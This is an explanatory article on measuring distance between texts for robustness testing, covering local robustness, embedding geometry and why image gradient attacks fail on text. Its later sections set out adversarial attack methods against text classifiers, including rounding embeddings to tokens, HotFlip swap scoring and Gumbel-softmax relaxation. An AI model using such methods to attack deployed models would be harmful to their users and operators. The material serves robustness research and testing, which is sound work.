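# Measuring distance between texts for robustness testing

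## What does a robustness test on text ask, and why does it need a distance?

A robustness test checks whether a model's output stays correct when its input changes in ways that should not matter. For a model that reads text, the input might be a product review, an exam question or a request to a chatbot. The change, or perturbation, might be a typo, a swapped word or a complete rewording. Such tests matter because benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions developers use to compare models, consist mostly of clean text, while users often write messily. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, stray spaces, extra context and paraphrases to eight popular benchmarks. Average performance fell by up to about 21%, and a single perturbation changed the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the drop may differ for current ones.

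A tester has to turn "ways that should not matter" into a rule that a computer can apply. The common rule is that the change must be small, and measuring smallness requires a distance, which is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number that grows as they become less alike. Images have a few standard distances, but text has no canonical one, as Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, a study of machine translation. The perturbations also vary from one laboratory to the next. *perturber* (2026) presents a shared catalogue of 68 text perturbations, on the grounds that each study now rebuilds its own and that small differences between versions make scores hard to compare.

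### Local robustness

The property at stake in most of this work is local robustness. A model f is locally robust at an input x, for a distance d and a limit ε, if

for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

Here x is the original input, x′ is any altered version of it, and f(x) is the model's output on x, for instance the label "positive". The tester picks the number ε (epsilon). All inputs within distance ε of x form a ball with centre x and radius ε, so the formula means that the model gives the same output for every input in the ball. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) applies this definition to language models that classify text.

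The formula compares f(x′) with f(x), not with the correct answer, so a model that gives the same wrong answer for x and every neighbour of x satisfies it. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses a stricter version for text, in which the correct label must outscore every other label on every text in the ball. Other testers get the same effect by starting only from inputs that the model already gets right. An adversarial example is then an x′ in the ball that has the same correct answer as x but that the model gets wrong.

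"Local" refers to the single input x. Global robustness would require the same of every possible x, which Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, consider too strong to be practical. For text, it is nearly absurd, because adding, deleting or replacing one character at a time can turn any text into any other. A model whose output never changed after a one-character edit would therefore give every text the same output. Tests stay local for this reason, but Mangal and colleagues also note that a local result gives no assurance about untested inputs, and that testers have no principled way to choose which inputs to test.

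Local robustness concerns the worst case, so a single failing x′ in the ball is enough to break it. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) contrasts it with the probability that the output stays the same when a tester draws x′ at random from the ball. For example, a sentence of 40 letters has 1,000 variants with one letter replaced (40 positions, 25 other letters for each). If a classifier keeps its label on 990 of them, the probability is 99%, but the classifier is not locally robust because the other 10 variants change its label.

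Levy and colleagues measured a probability of this kind exactly. They took 1,821 sentences from a standard sentiment test, ran every single-character replacement through a small language model, and got a robustness score of 94.61%. A sample of 500 sentences with 500 variants each gave 94.44%, so estimating a probability can take fairly little computation. Neither figure measures worst-case robustness, because an average over variants does not show how many sentences had at least one variant that failed.

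The quantity a tester needs depends on where the changes come from. A spammer can reword a message until it slips past a filter, so the tester needs to measure the worst case. For changes that come from hurried typing, Mangal and colleagues argue that the worst case is too strict, since a failure on a very unlikely x′ may be acceptable in practice. Measuring the probability of failure instead requires knowing how likely each x′ is. Typists hit a neighbouring key more often than a distant one, so a score that weights all letter replacements equally may differ from the rate of failure in real use.

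### How images supply a distance

A computer stores a grey image as a list of brightness values, one per pixel, which researchers commonly scale to run from 0 to 1. Subtracting one image from another, pixel by pixel, gives a list of differences, and a norm turns that list into a single number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in wide use:

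- L0 is the number of pixels that differ.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
- L∞ is the largest difference at any one pixel.

L2 and L∞ are norms given by the formula ‖v‖ₚ = (Σ|vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), where v is the list of differences. L2 uses p = 2, and L∞ is the limit as p grows. L0 counts the nonzero differences and is not strictly a norm, though it is named like one.

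Even for a four-pixel image, the choice of distance determines which inputs a robustness test covers. Suppose the pixels have brightness (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9). Changing them to (0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5) alters two pixels, by 0.3 and 0.4, so L0 = 2, L2 = √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 and L∞ = 0.4. Changing them to (0.3, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8) alters all four by 0.1, so L0 = 4, L2 = 0.2 and L∞ = 0.1. The first altered image is closer to the original by L0, but the second is closer by L2 and L∞. Of the two, a ball of L0 radius 2 around the original contains only the first, and a ball of L∞ radius 0.1 contains only the second.

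Norms suit images because a small enough value both limits how much the tester may change and makes it nearly certain that the correct answer stays the same. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, trace the use of L∞ to the intuition that if no pixel changes by more than some small amount, the image still belongs to the same class. Carlini and Wagner made a well-known image classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change nobody can see. They also caution that no distance perfectly measures what people perceive as similar, and they decline to say which norm is best.

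### Tokens, embeddings and metrics

Before text reaches a model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary, a fixed list that the developers settle in advance. The number is only a label, so token 500 is no more like token 501 than it is like token 9,000. The model therefore replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers that it can compute with. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, a survey by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), describes this embedding layer as an addition that models need for text but not for images. Words with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that lie near each other.

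A tester could reuse the L0 and L2 norms from images. L0 would then count the positions at which two texts have different words. Wang and colleagues object that this count does not depend on what the words mean, so a replacement close in meaning to the original word can have the same L0 as one contrary to it. L2 distances between embeddings are related to meaning, but only as far as the embeddings reflect it.

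Mathematicians reserve the word "metric" for distances, never negative, that satisfy three axioms:

- d(x, y) = 0 exactly when x and y are identical.
- d(x, y) = d(y, x), which is symmetry.
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality: a detour through y is never shorter than the direct way.

The three image distances are metrics, but many useful distances between texts are not, sometimes on purpose. If a distance is meant to track meaning alone, two perfect paraphrases should be at distance zero even though they are different texts, which violates the first axiom. Symmetry can also fail. "The film is superb" implies "the film is good" but not vice versa, so a distance based on implication depends on which text comes first.

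### One sentence and five variants

Consider a classifier that labels short reviews as positive or negative, and the sentence "the film is good".

| Change | Sentence | Correct label | Should the label stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | the film is good | positive | |
| Typo | the film is goood | positive | yes |
| Synonym | the movie is good | positive | yes |
| Opposite | the film is bad | negative | no |
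| Negation | the film is not good | negative | no |
| Paraphrase | I enjoyed watching it | positive | yes |

A reader can tell all of these sentences apart at a glance. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, the guide to an open-source library for attacks on language models, points out that two texts are indistinguishable only if they are identical. Researchers therefore use one of two weaker criteria, that the texts look alike or that they mean the same thing. A surface distance compares only characters, tokens or words. A semantic distance is meant to measure difference in meaning. The typo is a small change in both form and meaning. The negation adds one short word but reverses the verdict, while the paraphrase keeps the verdict but shares no words with the original.

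The last column of the table applies only to sentiment. For a classifier that sorts reviews into films and restaurants, "the film is bad" should keep the same label, and "I enjoyed watching it" no longer contains the word that identified the subject. Romanou and colleagues accordingly tie their criterion to the task. They accept a perturbation if it neither changes the expected answer nor removes information that the model needs to reach it. Michel and colleagues, who work with translation models, require the perturbation to preserve meaning, which is sensible because a change of meaning usually changes the correct translation.

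Suppose a tester picks a distance and a radius for which the ball around "the film is good" contains "the film is bad". A competent classifier switches to "negative", which the formula for local robustness counts as a failure. This is a false alarm, because the classifier was right to switch. Michel and colleagues give the example of "he's very friendly" as a perturbation of "he's very adversarial", a pair that a test with no check on meaning would accept as valid. The formula can also pass a classifier that is wrong. For example, a classifier that ignores the word "not" passes because it keeps the label "positive" for "the film is not good".

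The remedy is to add a condition:

for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and the same correct answer as x, f(x′) = f(x).

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) states a restriction of this kind for models in general, with a condition that an input must meet before it counts. For images of everyday objects and a small ε, a tester can usually leave the condition out. For text, the test depends heavily on it, and no program can check it without error. A program that could always determine whether two reviews deserve the same label would nearly solve the task under test.

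### Four jobs for a distance

Testers use distances to limit a search, to check that the correct answer still holds, to spread test cases over the input space, and to state a guarantee. A distance that works well for one of these purposes may work badly for another.

In a search for adversarial examples, the distance limits how much the text may change. In an example from TextAttack, a classifier mislabelled 43 of 200 film reviews before any attack. The search found a successful perturbation for 128 of the other 157, an attack success rate of 81.5%, which left only 29 of the 200 reviews (14.5%) correctly labelled under attack. The successful attacks changed 15.5% of the words on average, about three words in a review of typical length. An attack success rate means little without such a figure, because a looser limit allows every change that a tighter one does and can only add failures. A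 low rate is weak evidence of robustness, since the search may simply have been poor. Carlini and Wagner examined a defence for image classifiers that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and their own stronger attacks succeeded every time.

To check that the correct answer still holds, testers sort pairs of texts into those that share a correct answer and those that don't. A distance can do this if some threshold separates the two groups, but a language model or people can also judge the pairs directly. Romanou and colleagues had a language model judge 100 samples for each pairing of benchmark and perturbation. For the riskiest perturbations, such as typos and deleted words, three expert annotators labelled 35 samples per pairing. All crucial information had survived in 99.8% of the judged cases. However, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020)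 warns that people who rate the "similarity" of two sentences may give a high score because only a few words differ, even if their meanings are different.

A tester who wants varied test cases looks for large distances between them. Each run of a model costs money, and somebody has to assess the output, so ten near-copies of one test are mostly waste. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) start with a pool of candidate inputs, measure how far each one is from the nearest test already run, and run the farthest one next. If "the film is goood" has already been run, a suitable distance would favour "I enjoyed watching it" over another misspelling of "good". The candidates need not share a correct answer, because the tester compares each output with the expected answer for that input.

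A guarantee, or certificate, is a proof that no input within a stated distance of the original changes the output. Abad Rocamora and colleagues state theirs in Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Levenshtein distance is a metric, so it satisfies the triangle inequality. If the output is constant within radius 5 of x, and x′ lies at distance 2 from x, then the output is also constant within radius 3 of x′. The proof has to cover every string within the stated distance, including strings that no one would write and strings that mean the opposite. A certificate of radius 1 for "the film is now good" would mean that the classifier gives the same label to "the film is not good", which differs by one letter.

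## In what sense is text discrete and sparse?

Text is discrete in the sense that any two different texts differ by at least one whole symbol, so nobody can make an arbitrarily small change to a text. For example, "the film is now good" and "the film is not good" differ by one letter, and no text lies between them. Brightness on a continuous scale from 0 to 1 has no smallest change, because any change can be halved. In Levenshtein distance, a ball of radius 0.9 around a sentence contains only the sentence itself. At radius 1, the ball also contains every text one character edit away, and it gains no more texts until radius 2.

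Text is also sparse, because only a tiny share of the strings that its symbols can form are meaningful. A set can be discrete without being sparse, like the settings of a bicycle lock, where every combination of digits is valid. A model's token embeddings are sparse too, in that they occupy tens of thousands of isolated points in an otherwise empty space.

### Counting the neighbours

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible strings of 20 tokens, since each position can hold any token. Of these, C(20, k) × 49,999ᵏ differ from a given string at exactly k positions, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose the k positions and 49,999 is the number of other tokens each one can hold.

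| Tokens replaced | Number of texts | Time to run a model on all of them, at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999,980 | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 4.7 × 10¹¹ | 15 years |
| 3 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 million years |

These numbers are finite, so a tester could in principle determine whether a model is locally robust by trying every text in the ball. In practice, this is feasible only up to about one replacement. Levy and colleagues could test every replacement of a single character because an alphabet is far smaller than a vocabulary of tokens.

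Most of the neighbours are nonsense. Replacing the last word of "the film is good" with a random token is likely to produce something like "the film is Tuesday". The predictability of English gives a rough idea of how rare sensible strings are. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, had a language model predict each token of 925 stories from the tokens before it. The average of −ln P was 2.56, where P is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This is the same uncertainty as a choice among e^2.56 ≈ 13 equally likely tokens. With 13 suitable tokens at each of 20 positions, there would be about 2 × 10²² sensible strings, or about 2 in every 10⁷² of the total.

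That estimate could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The stories were about 100 to 2,500 tokens long, and the opening of a text is harder to predict than the rest. The calculation also counts only typical texts, leaving out odd ones that a reader could still understand. But even if 1,000 tokens were suitable at every position, only about 1 in 10³⁴ strings would make sense.

*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) provides a check at a more suitable length. It compares language models with the bounds that Claude Shannon derived from people guessing the next letter of a text. With 100 characters of context, or about 20 tokens, the models' results fell within those bounds. Text also kept getting more predictable as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, so in long texts the share of sensible strings falls even faster than a constant 13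 choices per token would imply.

Sensible texts are also sparse in the neighbourhood of a single text. If a dozen other tokens fit at each position, about 240 of the 999,980 one-token variants make sense, or roughly one in 4,000. A filter for fluent English could remove most of the nonsense but not the false alarms, because "bad" fits the gap in "the film is ___" as well as "good" does.

Sparseness also helps readers catch and correct mistakes. Zhong and colleagues cite Shannon's estimate that English is about 80% redundant, meaning that a letter carries about 1 bit of information, whereas each of 27 equally likely symbols (the letters and the space) would carry about 4.8. A reader can tell that "goood" is a mistake because it is not a word, and can find the intended word because few others are close to it. But if a typist writes "now" for "not", the sentence still makes sense, so the reader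 may not notice the mistake. Most harmful one-letter changes are of this rare kind, which turns one meaningful text into another.

### Balls of vectors and balls of words

A model computes with embeddings, so a tester can draw the ball around a text's embeddings instead of around the text. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) distinguishes two definitions of local robustness that this makes possible. A text of l words, each with an embedding of d numbers, becomes a list x of l × d numbers. For 20 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, x contains 81,920 numbers.

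- Local continuous robustness: f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in Ball_ε(x), the set of all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ₚ ≤ ε.
- Local discrete robustness: f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in D-Ball_ε(x), the part of Ball_ε(x) in which each of the l vectors is the embedding of a word in the vocabulary.

They prove that the continuous property implies the discrete one. D-Ball is a subset of Ball, so whatever holds throughout Ball holds throughout D-Ball. The reverse is generally false, because a model can give the same output for every real word in the ball and a different output for some vector between the words. That vector matches no real word, but it still breaks continuous robustness and limits the radius a tester can report, even if every actual text within a much larger radius is safe.

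A small ball around a word's embedding may contain no other word. Suppose a toy model has two-dimensional embeddings, with "good" at (1.0, 2.0), "nice" at (1.3, 2.4) and "bad" at (1.6, 1.2), and only the last word of "the film is good" can change. The straight-line distance from "good" is 0.5 to "nice" and 1.0 to "bad". A ball of radius 0.4 around "good" contains infinitely many vectors but no other word, so every model has discrete robustness at that radius. At radius 0.5 the ball includes "nice", so the test checks an actual substitution. At radius 1.0 it also includes "bad", and a classifier that correctly changes its prediction for that word fails the test.

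Experiments with real embeddings have run into the same difficulty. In *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) tested a classifier that recognises questions such as "are you a chatbot", using sentence embeddings, which represent each sentence as one vector. They could prove that the output stayed constant only up to a radius of 0.001, while the closest sentences in their data were about 0.05 apart.

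Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, counted how many altered sentences fell inside small regions of this kind. They generated 144,500 variants of such questions by misspelling, changing, deleting or reordering words. Cubes that extended 0.005 in each direction from the original sentences contained 1.95% of the variants. For a set of medical questions, the cubes contained 10 of 11,209 variants. Cubes ten times as wide contained 38% and 28% of the variants, respectively, but proofs mostly fail at that size. These figures depend on the embedding and do not apply to token embeddings, but they show that a guarantee covering infinitely many vectors can still cover hardly any sentences.

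La Malfa and Kwiatkowska object to both definitions because they cover only symbol-for-symbol changes. Every x′ has the same number of positions as x, so a tester can replace words or blank them out but cannot restructure the sentence. A model that is robust around "the movie was good" may handle "the film was nice" correctly and still fail on "an enjoyable thriller". A larger ε does not solve this, because a ball large enough to allow each word to be replaced by an unrelated one contains almost any sequence of words. They also point out that "good" and "bad" often have nearby embeddings. Models learn embeddings from the contexts words appear in, and opposites appear in similar ones.

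In their alternative, semantic robustness, a tester uses a linguistic rule, such as negation, instead of a ball to generate new texts whose correct labels are known. If the model's accuracy is p on the ordinary task and p′ on the generated texts, it is robust to the rule when the average of p′ is at least p − τ, for some small tolerance τ. If the rule changes the correct label, the model has to change its output too. This definition handles "not good" properly, but it measures average performance, whereas the two ball definitions concern the worst case. Someone also has to write each rule and ensure that its labels are correct.

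La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested networks of about 40,000 parameters that had been trained to classify sentences from film reviews. The networks scored about 90% on ordinary test sentences but only 40% to 48% on sentences with a negation, where random guessing would score 50%. Training some networks for continuous robustness, with ε set to 0.001 or 0.01 in an embedding space about 3.17 across, brought no consistent gain. At the smaller ε, one type of network improved from 38% to 50% on negation, while another fell from 47% to 29% on sentences that mix praise and criticism. BERT, a larger model pretrained on a great deal of text, scored 79% on negation without robustness training. These results suggest that robustness within a tiny ball is a different skill from understanding negation. All of these models are small by current standards, so the scores are weak evidence about newer ones.

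### Where token embeddings lie

Sorting vectors by the sign of each coordinate divides a 4,096-dimensional space into 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ ≈ 10¹²³³ regions. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can occupy at most 50,000 of them. Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024) examined three open models in *The structure of the token space for large language models* and concluded that most of the space is not near a token in any meaningful way.

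*LLaCO* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gaps in eight more recent models. It compared 4,096 sampled tokens from each model with the rest of the vocabulary by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Between 95% and 99.9% of the pairs had a cosine within 0.1 of zero, so nearly all pairs are almost perpendicular. The cosine between a token and its nearest neighbour averaged from 0.23 to 0.49, depending on the model. This is an angle of roughly 60 to 77 degrees, so even the closest token usually points in a rather different direction.

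Jia and colleagues also added random noise to one model's embeddings and checked which token best matched the direction of the result. The noise had to be about 14 times as long as the embedding before a different token was the best match in half of the trials. In so many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to every token's embedding, so a random step from one word does not lead towards any other word in particular.

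The tokens are also spread unevenly. In Moonlight-16B, one of the eight models, half of the sampled tokens had no neighbour with a cosine above 0.48, but the most crowded 1% had one above 0.80. A single radius for the whole vocabulary can therefore exclude every neighbour of one token and admit several neighbours of another. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee et al., 2025) found that the tokens near a given token often form a group with related meanings where the local dimension is low, but not where it is high.

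Local dimension measures how fast the number of points around a given point grows with the radius. On a flat surface, which has two dimensions, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples its area. In n dimensions, the number of evenly spread points within a radius r grows as rⁿ. A manifold is a space that looks flat close up and has the same n everywhere, such as the Earth's surface, where n = 2. Much AI research assumes that data lie near a gently curved manifold.

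Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested this assumption on four open models. They counted the other tokens within distance r of each token and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. On a manifold, the plot should be a straight line with slope n, at least for small r. They rejected the hypothesis at a token if the slope changed by more than chance would plausibly explain, using a significance level of 0.001 and correcting for the number of tests. They rejected it at 68 of 50,257 tokens in GPT-2, 33 of 32,016 in Llemma 7B, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral 7B and 54 of 50,254 in Pythia 6.9B.

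That is only about one token in a thousand, but even a few exceptions refute a claim about the whole space. The test does not show that the other tokens are regular. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a sharply curved manifold could also produce a rejection. They predict that prompts containing the irregular tokens will produce less stable outputs, but they did not measure outputs. Later work tends to keep a weaker version of the assumption. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026), for example, accepts the result and assumes a manifold, or a small union of manifolds, only within small neighbourhoods of related words.

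The variation in local dimension probably matters more to a tester than the rejected tokens do. At short range in GPT-2, a quarter of the tokens had an estimated dimension of 20 or less, and another quarter had 531 or more. Widening the radius by 1% would add about 22% more neighbours at dimension 20 but multiply them almost 200-fold at dimension 531. The estimates are noisy, and such growth cannot continue for long in a finite vocabulary, but equal increases in embedding distance clearly do not add equal numbers of words.

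### Pixels are integers too

Digital images are usually discrete too, although they are often contrasted with text as continuous. Cameras and image files commonly store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, as Casadio and colleagues mention in their 2022 paper, so images have a smallest step. Images are also sparse, since a random pattern of pixels looks like static. The number of neighbours doesn't distinguish text either. A small grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10³⁷⁴ variants in which no pixel changes by more than one level, far more than the number of 20-token strings.

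The steps between brightness levels in an image are much smaller than the steps between tokens. One level is about 0.4% of a pixel's range, and the levels are in order, so level 128 looks almost the same as 127 and 129. Researchers can therefore treat brightness as continuous, compute an altered image and round each pixel to the nearest level, which moves it by at most 0.2% of the range. In text, rounding a vector to the nearest token either restores the original word or jumps to a quite different point, which is one reason attacks built for images do not transfer directly to text.

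All 10³⁷⁴ variants of the small image also look the same to a person, whereas readers can see almost any change to a text. There are exceptions, such as replacing the Latin letter "a" with the Cyrillic one, which looks the same but is a different character to a computer. Casadio and colleagues also note that readers often overlook visible changes.

Changing one word can change the meaning of a text, while changing one pixel seldom changes what an image shows. A single word usually matters less in a longer text. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studied small classifiers on film reviews cut to at most 100 words. For some reviews, it proved that replacing any single word with any other word in the vocabulary would not change the classifier's label. A long review usually expresses its verdict several times,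 so one word rarely reverses it, whereas "The film is good" expresses its verdict only once. A limit of one changed word therefore allows a larger change in meaning in a four-word review than in a 100-word review.

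## Why do gradient attacks built for images fail on text, and what replaces them?

The standard attacks on image classifiers change every pixel slightly, in the direction that most increases the model's error. They find that direction by computing a gradient, which requires inputs that can change by tiny amounts. Text cannot change this way, so researchers have developed several workarounds. Some still use gradients, while others replace them with trial and error.

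### Gradient attacks on images

The loss L(x, y) measures how badly a classifier does on an input x with correct label y. A common choice is −ln P, where P is the probability the classifier gives y, so a confident correct answer has a loss near 0. An attacker looks for an input near x with a high loss.

The gradient ∇L lists, for each number in the input, how fast the loss rises as that number rises. A program gets the whole list from one backward pass, a calculation that runs through the network from output to input and costs about as much as a few ordinary runs of the model. For a small change δ,

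L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ∇L · δ,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. This is the first-order, or linear, approximation, which treats the loss as a straight slope around x.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) picks the δ that makes the last term largest while changing no pixel by more than ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L).

The sign is +1 for a positive gradient entry and −1 for a negative one. If a four-pixel image is (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9) and the gradient is (2, −1, 0.5, −3), then with ε = 0.01 the altered image is (0.21, 0.49, 0.51, 0.89), and the predicted rise in loss is 0.01 × (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 3) = 0.065. A real image has thousands of pixels, and their small contributions can add up to a large rise.

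Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))).

The projection Π moves any point that has left the ball back to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ ball, it resets each pixel that is outside its allowed range to the nearest end of that range. PGD recalculates the gradient at every step, so it follows a curved loss better than FGSM. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes PGD as the benchmark method for testing image models and notes that text had no equivalent.

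### Where the method breaks down

The loss has no gradient with respect to a token's number, because that number is only a row index into the embedding table. Computing a slope at token 500 would mean comparing the loss there with the loss at 500.001, and the table has no row 500.001.

The loss has a gradient with respect to the token embeddings, so a tester can use it to take a step in embedding space. But a small step ends between tokens, so the tester has to round the result to the nearest token to get a text.

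A toy example shows what happens next. Suppose a text has one position, each embedding is a single number, and the vocabulary has three tokens, at 0, 1 and 2. The text currently contains the token at 0, and the tester wants to raise the loss L(z) = z − 0.8z². The slope, 1 − 1.6z, equals 1 at z = 0, so the linear approximation around that point predicts a loss of z at any point z.

| Point | Predicted loss | True loss |
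|---|---|---|
| 0 (current token) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 (no token) | 0.1 | 0.092 |
| 1 (token) | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 (token) | 2 | −1.2 |

A step of 0.1 raises the loss almost as much as the gradient predicts, but 0.1 rounds back to 0 and the gain disappears. The tester could instead use the gradient to choose between the other two tokens, at 1 and 2. The gradient predicts a larger rise at 2, but the loss there is lower than at the start, and only the token at 1 raises it. The approximation's error is 0.8z², so it grows with the square of the distance z. It is 8% of the predicted rise at 0.1, 80% at 1 and 160% at 2.

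In an embedding space with many dimensions, rounding to the nearest token can undo even a long step. A step ends closer to another token than to the current one only if it covers more than half the distance between them, measured in the direction of the other token. If the cosine of the angle between the step and that direction is 0.1, the step has to be more than five times as long as the distance between the tokens. Most token embeddings are nearly perpendicular to one another, and the gradient need not point towards any of them.

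Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, argue that attacks relying on a linear approximation of the loss do poorly on text because swapping a word can move its embedding a long way. The approximation holds only close to the starting point, and even synonyms can have embeddings that are far apart. Common network components, such as those that replace every negative value with zero, also put kinks in the loss.

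### Rounding to the nearest token

The most direct adaptation runs the image attack on the embeddings, then rounds the altered vectors to real tokens. Gong, Wang and colleagues tried this in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods* (2018), using 300-dimensional embeddings and a vocabulary of about 2.2 million tokens. They measured the accuracy of small classifiers on the altered vectors and again on the rounded texts. The results for FGSM were as follows.

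| Input | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy on two-topic news |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 87.9% | 98.5% |
| Altered vectors, every ε tested | 12.1% | 1.5% |
| Rounded text, ε = 0.25 | 67.7% | 96.8% |
| Rounded text, ε = 0.30 | 40.7% | 91.1% |
| Rounded text, ε = 0.35 | 19.9% | 79.3% |
| Rounded text, ε = 0.40 | 13.3% | 65.0% |

At ε = 0.25, the attack on the news classifier succeeded almost completely before rounding and had almost no effect afterwards. A change of 0.25 in each of 300 coordinates has a straight-line length of 0.25 × √300 ≈ 4.3, so the steps were not short. Larger steps survived rounding more often, but they also push more words towards other tokens, without controlling which tokens. In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, made with a different image attack, a single replacement flipped the label of a film review by turning "sooooooo cliché" into "sooooooo TahitiNut",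 which no reader would accept as a rewording.

Taking many steps before rounding can help. In the toy example, repeated small steps lead to z = 0.625, where the slope is zero and the loss is 0.3125, and this rounds to 1, the best token. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested such a search on a task with a known answer: recovering a 10-token text from the internal vectors it produces in GPT-2 small. For each position, they adjusted a free vector step by step, then ran the model on the nearest tokens in turn until one matched. When they checked up to 2,000 tokens, they recovered about 14% of texts exactly with 250 steps and 84% with 2,000 steps. Checking up to 10,000 tokens raised this to 97.5%, so the right token was usually near the final vector without being the nearest. Most errors involved common words and punctuation, such as "the" and the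 comma, whose embeddings are crowded together.

They also ran an existing program that rounds to a real token at every step and rules out each token it has tried. It recovered all 100 test texts and was about 47 times as fast as their most accurate setting. Checking real tokens often therefore worked better than searching at length among vectors. However, a recovered text is easier to check than an attack, because only one token at each position reproduces the vectors.

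### Scoring swaps

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, avoided rounding by using the gradient to score actual swaps. They represent each token as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every item in the vocabulary, all 0 except for a 1 at the token in question. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the token's embedding, and a multiplication has a gradient where a lookup has none. Swapping token a for token b at position i turns one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The estimated change in loss is

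score(i, a → b) = ∂L/∂xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂L/∂xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾ = (e_b − e_a) · ∇ᵢL,

where xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ is the entry for b in the one-hot vector at position i, e_a and e_b are the two embeddings, and ∇ᵢL is the gradient for the embedding at position i.

One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every possible swap, whereas finding the exact effects would take a separate run of the model for each. To make several changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues use a beam search. In each round, the search keeps the b most promising altered texts, recalculates the gradient for each, and extends them by one more change. Over r rounds, this takes on the order of b × r passes in each direction. The same search using exact effects would take b × r × n × |V| runs, where n is the length of the text and |V| is the size of the vocabulary.

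The first attack targeted a classifier that processes news articles character by character and sorts them into four topics. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the predicted topic from World to Science and Technology. The search could change up to 10% of the characters and succeeded on 98% of articles. People's median accuracy fell only from 87.5% on clean articles to 85.7% on altered ones, so few of the successful attacks changed the topic for human readers.

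Word swaps worked much less well. On short film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. They required each new word to have the same part of speech as the original and an embedding with a cosine similarity to the original's above 0.8, and they excluded common function words. When Hou and colleagues ran HotFlip against BERT on the same kind of reviews and let it change a quarter of the words, it succeeded on 56%. The classifiers also differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the limits on the swaps, so the 2% figure is weak evidence about the gradient itself.

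HotFlip would choose the wrong token in the toy example because its score is the linear approximation. A tester can catch the mistake by running the model on both candidates, so the gradient is only needed to produce a shortlist that includes a good swap.

### Blending tokens

Another approach, relaxation, replaces the choice of a token with a blend of tokens that can change gradually. In Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, each position i has a probability πᵢⱼ for every token j in the vocabulary. The model receives the average of all the embeddings, weighted by these probabilities:

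e(πᵢ) = Σⱼ πᵢⱼ eⱼ, with πᵢⱼ = exp(Θᵢⱼ) / Σᵥ exp(Θᵢᵥ).

The numbers Θᵢⱼ can take any value, so ordinary gradient methods can adjust them. At the end, the tester draws real tokens according to the probabilities.

A blend of tokens can have a high loss even when the tokens drawn from it have a low average loss, as the toy example shows. The loss there peaks at 0.3125, when z = 0.625. A blend of 37.5% of the token at 0 and 62.5% of the token at 1 gives this z, and so does a blend of 68.75% of the token at 0 and 31.25% of the token at 2. Tokens drawn from the first blend have an average loss of 0.125, and tokens drawn from the second have an average loss of −0.375.

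Guo and colleagues narrow this gap with a formula known as the Gumbel-softmax. It adds a random number gᵢⱼ to each Θᵢⱼ and divides by a temperature T:

π̃ᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ)/T).

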